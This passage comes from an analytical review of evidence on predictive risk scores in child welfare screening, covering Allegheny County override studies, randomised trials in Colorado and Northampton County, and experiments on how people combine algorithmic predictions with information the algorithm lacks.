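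Cheng and colleagues used the recalculated scores, so until December 2017 some of the apparent overrides were disagreements with scores that staff never saw. A screener who followed an incorrect displayed score of 12 would count as having overridden the correct score of 16. Fogliato and colleagues used the displayed scores and set their hypothetical rule to screen in as many referrals as the staff did. They found a gap of 15 points under the rule, smaller than the one Cheng and colleagues found, and a gap of 9 points under the staff's decisions.

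The paper's title suggests that workers corrected the tool's treatment of Black families. Staff screened out 22.3 per cent of all Black children against the rule, compared with 17.6 per cent of all white children. They screened in 13.1 per cent of all Black children against the rule and about 19.5 per cent of all white children. (The paper's text gives 29.5 per cent for the last figure, which doesn't fit its own totals.) These figures also allow a simpler explanation, because the rule would have screened in a far larger share of Black children, which left more of them for staff to screen out.

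It is more informative to compare children for whom the rule recommended the same thing, as the table does using the study's counts.

| What the rule would have done | What staff did | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen in | Screened out | 31 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Screen out | Screened in | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |

Staff were slightly more likely to have a Black child investigated than a white child with the same recommendation. The racial gap still narrowed because staff overrode the rule for more than a third of children, in both directions and in both groups. Frequent overrides will shrink a gap in a rule's decisions even if staff pay no attention to race. If staff had overridden the rule for Black children at the same rates as for white children, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9.

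Given this calculation, the smaller gap alone is not evidence that workers spotted and corrected racial bias in the score. The calculation doesn't show that staff were biased either, because Black children may have had higher scores than white children within each of the two groups, or more serious allegations.

### The reasons workers gave

Cheng and colleagues also interviewed staff in July 2021, during the same visits Kawakami and colleagues describe. Some of the overrides they report rest on facts that clearly matter. In one referral, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had many earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because there was little point in investigating a home where the child was not living.

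Another referral had a low-risk notice, but the caller alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The family had one earlier referral for a similar reason. The screener planned to override the notice because the allegation was so serious.

Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. Adjusting for this would tend to narrow the racial gap, because Black families in the county have more of this contact on average. Five screeners said they considered a family's race to allow for bias in who gets reported. Others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

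These explanations are plausible, but they come from interviews in 2021, when staff used version 3 of the tool, whereas the decisions in the data date from 2016 to 2018 and involved version 1. The researchers also showed participants charts of the racial gap before asking about it. The interviews therefore suggest how overrides could narrow the gap, but they don't show that overrides narrowed it for these reasons in the earlier period.

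The smaller gap came with lower accuracy on the outcomes that version 1 predicted. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to screen in as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the rule would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff were right for 46.5 per cent. By Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, staff were right in about 44 per cent of the cases where they departed from the rule.

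A figure of 44 per cent would be a poor record for predicting removals and new referrals, but the interviews suggest that staff were mostly asking whether a child was safe now, whether there was food in the house and whether an adult was using drugs. Their decisions could also change the outcome, since an investigation makes a removal more likely. The figure is therefore a reason not to assume that most overrides are correct, but it does not measure how well staff protected children.

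### What changed when the tool arrived

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examined whether the racial gap changed when the county introduced the AFST. They compared nearly 80,000 referrals from before and after August 2016. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two studies.

| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap with staff using the tool | Gap under a rule based on the score |
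|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | 11 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 points | 8 points | Not estimated |

A tool that would produce a larger racial gap than its users if it decided alone can still reduce the gap when they start using it. For example, staff may follow the score when it is very high and otherwise decide much as before. The tool would then lead them to screen in high-risk white children whom they used to screen out, while its recommendations about other children would have little effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with a score-only rule as purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to decide alone, but the comparison is still relevant to anyone who proposes full automation.

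Their more detailed results fit this explanation. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the racial gap in screening fell by 6 points, or 65 per cent. Referrals that staff had screened out but in which a child entered foster care within six months also fell as a share of all referrals, by 22 per cent for White children and 11 per cent for Black children. This suggests that the tool drew attention to high-risk White families in particular. Racial gaps also varied less between individual screeners after the tool was introduced. Before then, several of the 29 screeners in this part of the analysis had very large gaps in their decisions.

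A smaller gap could be harmful if Black children were in more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the racial gap among children with the same likelihood of entering foster care within six months if the county left them at home. Nobody can observe that outcome for every child, so they calculated a range. The gap fell from roughly 9–10 points to 6–7, so some difference that risk could not explain remained.

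Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk protocol and its default. But in their study of the fault, Fogliato and colleagues found that most referrals that qualified for a high-risk notice during the first 17 months did not get one, which complicates this explanation. The racial gap still fell sharply in 2016, the year the tool arrived, and later partly widened again, except among high-scoring referrals. Fogliato and colleagues also found that staff screened in qualifying referrals at about the same rate with or without the notice. Without the notice, staff still saw high scores, which may have had much the same effect. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues sorted referrals by their version 3 score, so their high-risk group does not exactly match the referrals that qualified at the time.

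Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can attribute the change to the AFST, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and changed other practices around the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly address this by using a longer run of earlier data and adjusting for allegations, reporters and children's ages. For removals from home, they also made a comparison with referrals that the county must always investigate. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points relative to those referrals, but this estimate is only weakly significant.

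Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. They built the AFST under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a data analytics consulting company. Cheng and colleagues relied on the county for data and access but analysed the data independently. Chouldechova, who worked on the fault studies, had earlier written about the AFST with Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. These ties don't invalidate the findings, but the disagreement over what the tool achieved would be easier to settle if a team with no ties to the developers repeated the before-and-after analysis.

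### Newer and more senior staff

Many of the staff in the fault study had learned to screen referrals before the AFST existed, so they had practice in reading a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who started work after its introduction, and so lacked that practice, would cope as well with wrong scores.

Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had screened referrals before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also much more likely to screen referrals in, even after the researchers adjusted for the score and other features of the case.

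Newer workers may follow the score because they have less knowledge to check it against, which would make them more exposed to a fault like the one in 2016. Or they may follow it because they have fewer old habits to defend, in which case they might make better use of a sound score. The study measures agreement with the score, so it can't show which group made better decisions for children. It does suggest that an office's reliance on a tool can grow through staff turnover alone.

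### A score available only in the morning

Because of a technical limit in the case management system, screening teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to estimate the tool's effect. Their data contain about 130,000 pairs of one child and one referral, from October 2020 to September 2023. The county introduced the tool in December 2021.

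Like the Colorado tools, this one predicts removal and leaves out the current allegation. Teams of up to four people had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. A supervisor or administrator led each meeting and could open the score, but managers told teams to discuss referrals as they had before.

The effects were modest. Teams were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to screen in referrals in the lowest risk category when they had access to the score. The smaller estimate, from the version with the most adjustments, is not statistically significant. The drops were larger, about 9 points for low-risk and medium-risk referrals, in the analysis of whether teams actually used the score. That comparison is less reliable because teams chose when to consult the tool.

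The effects were strongest in the first months and later faded, even though teams opened the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned what they could from the tool or learned to disregard it. The data don't show which explanation is right. If workers had learned from the tool, their afternoon decisions should have improved too, whereas if they had disregarded it, those decisions would have stayed much the same.

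This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regressions use about 6,800 or 22,800 observations. The abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool was introduced, but according to the body of the paper, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, but the two also saw somewhat different kinds of referrals. Without knowing how the sessions differed beforehand, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the tool.

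The results also depend on the choice of analysis. According to the abstract, low-risk referrals shifted towards a less intrusive form of assessment. In the analysis with the most adjustments, however, referrals in the lowest risk category were about 6 points more likely to go to a formal investigation when the team used the tool. Vaithianathan is again one of the two authors, though the main finding does little to promote such tools.

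The tool displayed high-risk scores in orange and very high ones in red. Referrals just above the threshold for red were more likely to be screened in and formally investigated than those just below it, although their predicted risks were almost the same. The researchers found no such increase at the other colour boundaries. Workers may therefore react to a red label as well as to the information it is based on.

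### What judges see beyond the file

Child protection records make it hard to tell whether workers' private information improves their decisions, partly because of selective labels. Courts offer a better test because researchers can compare lenient judges with strict ones. At a bail hearing, the judge decides whether a defendant must wait for trial in jail, and sees things not in the file, such as the defendant's manner in court.

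In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used bail records from New York City to test whether judges' own observations help. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. Their simulations suggested that releasing people according to this model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more defendants.

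A second model predicted what the judges themselves would do, using only the information in the file. It copied the way judges usually weigh the records but left out anything particular to the hearing, such as the defendant's appearance or the judge's mood. The model made better decisions than the real judges, so whatever moved them away from their usual pattern was, on average, noise rather than a signal of risk.

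The judges in this study were not overriding a score, and seeing someone briefly in court provides different information from a teacher's account of two hungry children. But like the emergency doctors whom Alur and colleagues studied, the judges had extra information and still did worse than a simpler method.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They estimated the quality of each judge's overrides separately. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

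The researchers found signs that the better judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events. An average across all judges would have hidden this group. The same could be true in Allegheny County, where staff were right in an estimated 44 per cent of their departures from the rule. That average may combine a few screeners with good judgement and many with worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared individual screeners' racial gaps, but not the accuracy of their overrides.

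### What job-seekers know about themselves

Employment offices can also get information from job-seekers themselves. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three predictions about the same newly unemployed people in Germany. The job-seekers estimated their own chance of finding work within six months, their caseworkers said whether they expected each person to find work in that time, and a machine learning model made a prediction from administrative data.

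Selective labels are less of a problem here, because researchers can find out who went back to work whatever the caseworker expected. The study found that job-seekers' and caseworkers' assessments sometimes contained information that the model had not captured. This result supports the value of private information more than the one from the New York courts does. A job-seeker may know, for example, that a former employer has promised to take them back in spring, and a caseworker can learn this by asking.

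Different people have the knowledge in each setting. A judge in a short hearing has to guess what a defendant's manner means, while a job-seeker can report a concrete plan. Call screeners are in between, because they can question the caller but usually make their recommendation before anyone has spoken to the parents. If the brothers' mother has just started a job with night shifts and arranged for their grandmother to cook, she may be the only person who could explain both the missed meals and the new arrangement.

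## What randomised trials in child protection agencies found

Past records cannot show how families would have fared if staff had decided without the score, because referrals handled with a score usually differ in other ways from referrals handled without one. Haim and Vaithianathan faced this problem when they compared morning and afternoon meetings. A randomised trial avoids it by selecting at random which referrals come with a score. At least three such trials have taken place in child protection agencies, two in Colorado and one in Northampton County.

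### The Colorado trial

The fullest results come from the trial by Grimon and Mills. It covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals over 17 months, and about 170 workers took part in the screening teams. When a household first came up for screening, a computer assigned the mother, along with her children, to one of two groups. The team could open the tool and see the scores for one group, but saw no score for the other and held its usual discussion.

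A family that was referred again stayed in its original group, and the average child appeared on slightly more than two referrals during the study period. The trial therefore compares having the tool throughout with not having it at all, at least until the county made it available for every family at the end of March 2022.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, also ran the randomisation, and in the first months its software overwrote some families' group assignments. Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. The attempted repair then assigned children with no recorded mother individually and moved all siblings into the tool group if any of them landed there. As a result, three such siblings had a one in eight chance of being in the comparison group instead of one in two. The researchers adjusted for this, and the two groups looked similar on the characteristics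 they checked.

The researchers judged the tool by statewide hospital records, which neither the developers nor the screening teams had seen. Their harm index combines six counts for each child: urgent visits, injuries, emergency visits that good care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or other substances, intentional injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. It excludes the first 30 days after the referral because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for a previously untreated problem.

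With the tool available, injury-related hospital visits fell by 21 per cent, or about 3 visits per 100 children. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between children). Children in foster care scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on the index than other children in the trial, so the effect is about a tenth of that gap.

If the tool had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would occur in about one trial in 22 (p = 0.046). For injuries alone, the p-value is 0.068, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the index runs from a fall of 0.009, which would hardly matter, to a fall of 0.091.

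Grimon and Mills had listed most of their hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. When they added up the visits in several other ways, the p-values were between 0.045 and 0.10. An index that recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit fell by less, and the fall was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit seems to be concentrated among a few children with many visits. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool prevented two thirds of the cases in the worst one per cent of the index, but one per cent of this sample is only about 47 children.

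Another possible explanation for the result, that parents avoided hospitals for fear of another report, seems unlikely because the total number of hospital visits barely changed and less urgent visits did not fall.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families. They screened in about 30 per cent of children with or without the tool, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a small change could have gone undetected. New referrals and removals did not change significantly either.

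### How a score could help when teams don't follow it

Grimon and Mills propose that the risk score reduced harm by changing what the teams paid attention to, rather than by leading them to investigate more high-scoring children.

A team still looks up the family's history, but the score shows how the whole history compares with other families', so the team no longer has to work out whether four old referrals are many or few. It can then give more attention to what the score cannot reflect, such as the new allegation, who has custody, how the other children are, and what has changed recently. This gives the team a better idea of which children are in danger, so it investigates more of those children, and the investigations prevent some injuries.

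Suppose the two hungry brothers had scores of 8 and 9. The team would know that their history was not alarming and could spend its time on why they had started coming to school hungry this month. It might ask whether the parents had separated and whether the boys went hungry in both homes. The team could do this without treating a 9 as a reason to close the case.

Psychologists distinguish between effort caused by how information is presented, such as searching through a disorganised file, and effort that the problem itself demands, such as judging whether a child is safe. On this account, the tool reduced the first kind of effort and left people with more capacity for the second.

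The researchers also give the idea a mathematical form. A child has a true risk r, and the team forms an impression m, which equals r plus some random error ε. The team's best estimate of the risk is then

estimate = (1 − γ) × α + γ × m, with γ = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ε)),

where α is the average risk among referred children and V stands for variance, a measure of spread. The noisier the impression, the smaller γ becomes and the closer the team should stay to the average.

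Suppose the average risk is 10 on an invented scale and the team's impression of one child is 16. If true risk and error have equal variance, γ, the weight on the team's impression, is one half and the estimate is 13. If the tool halves the variance of the error, γ rises to two thirds and the same impression gives an estimate of 14. An agency that investigates at estimates of 13.5 or more would now visit this child. The score isn't a separate term in the formula because it only makes the team's impression more reliable. The reduction in error is an assumption of the model, so the model can't be evidence that the tool reduced error.

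### Evidence from the discussion notes

Grimon and Mills searched the teams' discussion notes for signs that the tool changed what the teams paid attention to. Words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", appeared in the notes for 59 per cent of children without the tool and 4.1 percentage points more often with it (p = 0.059). Words about time, such as "new", "current" and "prior", appeared for 65 per cent without the tool and 4.3 points more often with it (p = 0.039).

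These are small changes with borderline p-values, and the researchers chose the word lists to fit the ways they thought the tool might work. The list of time words includes "now" and "sober" but also "history", "previous" and "same concern", so a team that talked more about old referrals would raise the count as much as one that concentrated on the new call. Family words may have risen simply because the screen listed a score for each child, which reminded people that there were siblings.

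The researchers also tested whether a computer could use the topics in the notes to identify which teams had access to the tool. Given one set of notes from each group, it would correctly identify the set from the team with the tool about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests the discussions differed, but only slightly.

The tool also did not clearly save time. Discussions were perhaps a minute shorter, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. If the score did free up the teams' attention, they must have used about the same amount of discussion time differently.

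Grimon and Mills accept that they can't fully separate the effect of the score's information from the effect of seeing any score. Any number on the screen might prompt workers to think harder about a family's history. Grimon and Mills found no reduction in harm in cases where workers tried to open the score and failed, which suggests that the prompt to look was not enough on its own. However, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

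### Evidence from the children investigated and left alone

There is better evidence that the teams chose different children for investigation. Randomisation gave the two groups the same average danger at the start, and the teams screened out about the same share of each. If the screened-out children in the tool group later came to less harm than those in the other group, the teams must have sent more of the endangered children in the tool group to investigators.

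The harm index of screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, a difference significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Some of these children were investigated after a later referral, which could affect the comparison. However, the researchers found a similar but less precise result among children whom no team screened in during the trial.

Investigators' records are consistent with this. Among screened-in children, investigators found injuries in about 6 per cent of the group without the tool and 11 per cent of the group with it. This is the firmest result on targeting because it comes from the agency's own files instead of hospital data, is significant at the 5 per cent level, and concerns injuries that already existed when the investigator arrived. The investigators did not have access to the tool. They could have read a score in the team's notes, though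 Grimon and Mills heard of nobody doing so.

The tool seems to have changed which children with scores of 16 to 20 the teams investigated. Without it, the high-scoring children they investigated had less hospital-recorded harm in the previous six months than those they did not investigate. With it, that gap disappeared, although the teams could not see medical records. Better selection could explain how harm fell even though the teams investigated about as many high-scoring children with the tool as without it.

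Grimon and Mills also drew a thousand random subsamples of children and found that overall harm fell most in the subsamples where harm among screened-out children fell most. They take this as support for their explanation. But about 70 per cent of children were screened out, so any fall in harm among them, even one due to chance, lowers the overall average by about 0.7 times as much. They report a relationship of 0.72, close to what this arithmetic would produce on its own.

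### Complex cases

If the tool works by freeing attention, it should help most with complex cases. The researchers used three signs to identify these cases. The table shows the change in the harm index when the tool was available, calculated from their estimates.

| Sign of a complex case | Share of children | Change in harm, complex cases | Change in harm, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's notes express uncertainty | 52 per cent | −0.10 | 0.00 |
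| The discussion lasted 15 minutes or more | 27 per cent | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| The child had a recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment | 16 per cent | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the benefit is in complex cases, whichever sign is used to identify them. The difference in benefit between complex and other cases is significant at the 5 per cent level for the first and third signs, and at the 10 per cent level for long discussions.

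The pattern fits the attention explanation, but also fits others. Children with any of these signs suffered more harm than average even without the tool, so there was more to prevent. The third sign is a particularly poor measure of how hard the team found the case, because the team did not know about the hospital visit. It mostly identifies children who were already being hurt or neglected, and any method of finding such children would show its largest benefit among them.

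The results are stronger evidence that targeting improved than that the proposed explanation is correct. Testing that explanation directly would require changing what teams focus on without showing them a score, for example by asking them to discuss custody and recent changes in every case.

### What changed between drafts

Older accounts of this trial give different numbers. A January 2025 draft reported that injuries fell by 29 per cent and the harm index by 0.06 standard deviations. Its hospital results covered only the 3,431 children referred in the first year of the trial, a restriction the researchers had not planned. The February 2026 version includes all 4,681 children and adds substance exposure to the index. In that version, the fall in injuries is 21 per cent and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

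In a still earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that teams with the tool became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. They have since withdrawn this finding, which disappeared when they excluded 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow meeting where workers did not use the tool.

The third change concerns disparities. The 2025 draft stated that the tool halved the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income. Grimon and Mills have since corrected their test of this claim. They still estimate that each gap shrank by more than half, but none of the four reductions is statistically significant on its own, with p-values from 0.10 for girls to 0.55 for Black children. The sample included only 170 Black children.

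The small number also limits what the trial can show about who gets investigated. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were far more likely to screen in Black children than other children, and this gap almost disappeared when the tool was available. The planned test, which used the whole scale from 1 to 20, found a smaller change that was not statistically significant.

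### Would the algorithm have done as well alone?

In the trial, teams did better with the tool than without it. Complementarity also requires that teams do better than the tool alone. The trial did not test this, because legal rules about which allegations the agency must investigate prevented it from letting the tool decide referrals for any group of families.

Grimon and Mills therefore devised a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated. They applied it to the group without the tool, where each child falls into one of four categories.

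| | Rule would screen in | Rule would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Team screened in | Use the harm that followed | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Team screened out | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigating | Use the harm that followed |

The result in the top right cell is a best case for the algorithm. It rests on the most generous assumption, because the researchers assume that a rule leaving these children at home would have done them no harm. Some of the children had a clear allegation of abuse and little history, and leaving them at home might have exposed them to serious harm.

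Nobody knows the benefit in the bottom left cell, so the researchers tried a range of values. A child's harm could not fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits. This floor limits what the rule can achieve, because most children in the trial had no hospital visit of any kind after their referral, so an investigation could not have improved their score on the index.

If investigations are assumed to have realistic benefits, the teams with the tool had slightly better outcomes than the best-case algorithmic rule, but the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If investigations are assumed to help a great deal, the two were about equal. Grimon and Mills nonetheless conclude that people and the tool together did better than either would have alone. The comparison with people alone supports this. The real rule would probably fall short of its best case, so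 it is plausible that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but the comparison does not establish it.

The result also applies only to this tool. The researchers repeated the exercise with a rule based on perfect foresight, under which the children who later suffered most were investigated. This rule could outperform the teams if investigations were effective enough, so a better algorithm might too, even though this one probably would not.

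An agency is more likely to consider investigating high-scoring cases by default, as in Allegheny County, than full automation. Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams had not investigated. Without the tool, harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so a default to investigate might have caught children whom the teams were missing. With the tool, it was only 0.1 standard deviations above (p = 0.070 for the change). Teams that could see the score had apparently already found most of the endangered children in this band, so a default would mainly have added investigations of children who were not endangered.

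The hypothetical automated rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those groups.

### Northampton County: the score during investigations

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial at a later stage of the process. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which investigations needed closer scrutiny, and for a randomly selected subset of referrals they received a risk score alongside the standard case records.

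When supervisors had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care and more received services. Little changed for lower-risk children. The county also received fewer further reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care has left the home that people were worried about, so some of the fall may simply result from the extra placements. Hospital records like those used in Colorado would help to show whether the children were also safer. Foster care is also very hard on families, and whether the extra placements were justified depends on what would have happened to those children at home.

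The Northampton score may predict removal, as the scores in the two Colorado trials do. If so, when supervisors place more high-scoring children in care because of their scores, the score will look more accurate in later data even if it has become no better at identifying danger.

### Douglas County: a small trial of a similar tool

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the oldest of the three trials, in Douglas County. It was already under way when Vaithianathan and colleagues described the tool in December 2019. The three researchers later took part in the study of the county's meeting transcripts.

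Researchers in one trial randomised by team and day, so a team could open the tool for all its referrals on some days and for none on others. A family that was referred again might have a score at one meeting and not at the next. Grimon and Mills point out that the design of their own trial was better suited to following what happened to children over time. Randomising whole meetings also gives less information than randomising the same number of referrals individually, because the same people decide all of a team's cases that day.

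The Douglas County trial found modest effects, including a small saving in time, but it had limited statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard formula, a trial needs more than 8,000 referrals in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change as small as a rise from 30 to 32 per cent in the share screened in, and even more if it randomises whole meetings. The transcripts are consistent with a small effect, since teams seldom changed a decision to match the score. Wildeman and colleagues found no principled resistance to algorithms among the caseworkers, so outright refusal to use the tool probably doesn't explain this.

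This result is consistent with the one from the other Colorado county. Teams there also didn't change how many families they investigated, and the researchers found the benefit only when they looked at which children were later hurt. In both counties, a trial that measured only screening decisions would have found almost no effect.

### What staff knew when they saw the score

The three trials differ in who saw the score and in what those people already knew.

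| Trial | Who saw the score | What they already had | How decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Screening teams, before deliberating | The call, the family's history, some criminal justice records | No more investigations, but better-chosen ones |
| Baron and colleagues, Northampton County | Supervisors, during investigations | The standard case records | More placements and services at the highest risk |
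| Fitzpatrick and colleagues, Douglas County | Screening teams, after an initial view | The call, the family's history, court records | Modest changes, measured imprecisely |

The two Colorado tools were similar, and so were the meetings, but teams in the trial county saw the score before they deliberated, while teams in Douglas County saw it after reaching an initial view. This timing could matter because, if the score helps by influencing the discussion, teams need to see it before the discussion ends. Neither trial varied the timing, so this remains a guess.

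The supervisors in Northampton County responded most to the level of the score. This is more surprising, because an investigation can uncover facts that no hotline call contains, such as the state of the home or what a child tells an investigator in private. People with more information of their own should have more grounds for departing from a score. One possible reason is that the supervisors faced a different question. A long history can't settle whether a new allegation meets the legal standard, but it is more relevant to a supervisor who is considering foster care or services and the child's longer-term prospects. Supervisors also depend on what investigators tell them, so they may know less about the family than the file suggests.

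Following a score and using it to direct attention can lead to the same decisions. Baron and colleagues describe the supervisors' task as allocating scarce attention. A high score may have led a supervisor to examine a case more closely and find a danger that justified a placement. In that case the score directed attention towards particular families, whereas in the Colorado trial it seems to have directed attention towards particular facts about each family. Placements would rise in the same way if a supervisor simply trusted a score of 20, so we cannot tell from the decisions alone how supervisors used the score.

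Workers' knowledge of the tool may matter as much as their knowledge of the family. Grimon and Mills believe it helped in their trial that workers knew the score covered the family's history but not the current call. They add that the agency deliberately limited the tool's information, partly to remind workers that their own expertise was still needed. They suggest that designers might withhold some data from a tool, provided its predictions stay accurate, so that its users keep a clear advantage over it in some area.

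The suggestion is reasonable, but the trial did not test it. It compared one narrow tool with no tool, and the same workers, with the same training, decided the cases in both groups. None of the three trials randomised what staff were told about the data missing from the score. Such a trial would show every team the score but tell only half of them what data it lacks.

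## What experiments on telling people about missing information found

Researchers have run online experiments to test how telling people about missing data affects their predictions of house prices. Others have studied how people combine an algorithm's prediction with facts it lacks, in tasks such as forecasting sales and reading X-rays. Separating three kinds of disclosure that people often confuse makes the results easier to compare. The table illustrates them using the two hungry brothers' referral, with invented wording for the messages.

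| What the agency adds to the score | What the screener might read | What the message leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the model's inputs | The score uses past referrals, jail records and the type of allegation | How much each input counted for this family |
| An explanation of this score | Few past referrals lowered the score, and the mother's age at birth raised it | Whether anything outside the records matters |
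| A prompt about missing facts | The score does not cover who looks after the boys in the afternoon | How far to adjust the score |

A worker who asks where a score comes from could want any of these. A list of inputs is most useful for avoiding double counting, whereas a prompt can lead the screener to make another call.

### Reminders about hidden features

Holstein and colleagues tested prompts about missing facts on 664 people in the United States, who predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. For each house, they saw eight facts, such as the year it was built, and a price predicted by a simple statistical model. The researchers had withheld three of the eight facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This lowered the model's accuracy from 81 per cent to about 70.

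The three facts would have raised the model's price for half the houses and lowered it for the other half, so participants could not do well by always guessing higher than the model. For the first 12 houses, participants learned the real price after each prediction. For the last 12, which counted towards the results, they received no feedback. Everyone earned $6, and the most accurate tenth earned another $6.

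The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups.

| Group | What participants read about the model's gaps | Average error compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Nothing | $17,466 smaller |
| Initial prompt | One notice before the first house, naming the three missing facts | $15,560 smaller |
| Initial prompt and reminders | The same notice, and the three facts highlighted at every house | $20,226 smaller |

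All three groups were more accurate than the model, by about $17,800 on average. The group with reminders did best, but neither prompted group differed significantly in accuracy from the group with no prompt.

The reminders did change how people reached their predictions. Holstein and colleagues tested how well the model's price and the three hidden facts alone could explain each prediction. With reminders, the unexplained part fell to almost half. The change came entirely from the 172 people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Such people in the other two groups seem to have relied more on their own reading of all eight facts, and they often distrusted the model.

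One participant who had seen only the initial notice ignored the model's predictions, "especially since they were missing information". Caseworkers in Douglas County argued much the same when they disagreed with a score. A participant who saw the reminders assumed that the model was "taking an average stance" on the facts it lacked, and adjusted the price up or down from its prediction. This is close to the correct method, because a model that lacks a fact in effect averages over the values the fact could take.

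Among the 492 people with less experience of browsing homes, the initial prompt alone made predictions slightly worse, increasing error by 0.035 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it reduced trust in the model without showing people how to correct it, whereas constant reminders limited their doubts to three specific facts. The evidence for this harm is weak because the increase was only just statistically significant. Even that probably overstates the certainty, since the analysis allowed for differences between houses but not between people, each of whom made 12 of the predictions.

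The researchers give two reasons why the reminders may not have improved accuracy. People can scan eight facts in a few seconds, and the feedback during practice let them discover which facts the model was handling badly. When participants described their method afterwards, 80 per cent mentioned at least one of the hidden facts, so a reminder had little to add.

The experiment used the type of heating to test for double counting. Heating type predicted prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 per cent, because the other features already carried most of the same information. During practice, less experienced people who had seen a prompt tried to use the heating in their predictions. By the test phase they had stopped, presumably because they had learned from the real prices that it didn't help. Ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating,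 which may have made this easier to learn.

### Extra facts and fixed weights

In another house-price experiment, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, analysed 101 people's estimates of the listing prices of 15 houses. The AI model used the address, the size, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also showed about half of the participants a photograph of the house, which the model did not have. Everyone made an estimate alone, then adjusted it after seeing the model's prediction.

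| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person adjusting the AI's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People who worked with the AI and had the photograph were clearly more accurate than the AI alone. Those who worked with it without the photograph roughly matched it, so the extra information seems to be what made working together worthwhile. In both groups, people working alone did much worse than the AI, so people can add something useful to a tool that is far more accurate than they are.

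For some houses, a person's first estimate was more accurate than the AI's, so the person could have improved the result by sticking to it. Hemmer and colleagues calculate that people captured only 34 per cent of this possible gain without the photograph and 45 per cent with it. The gain they captured with the photograph averaged $27,860 per house, but they lost $12,789 of it by making other predictions worse than the AI's.

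One explanation is that people don't distinguish between the cases where they know something extra and the cases where they don't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice-weighting. The person averages two predictions,

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction,

and uses the same weight w every time.

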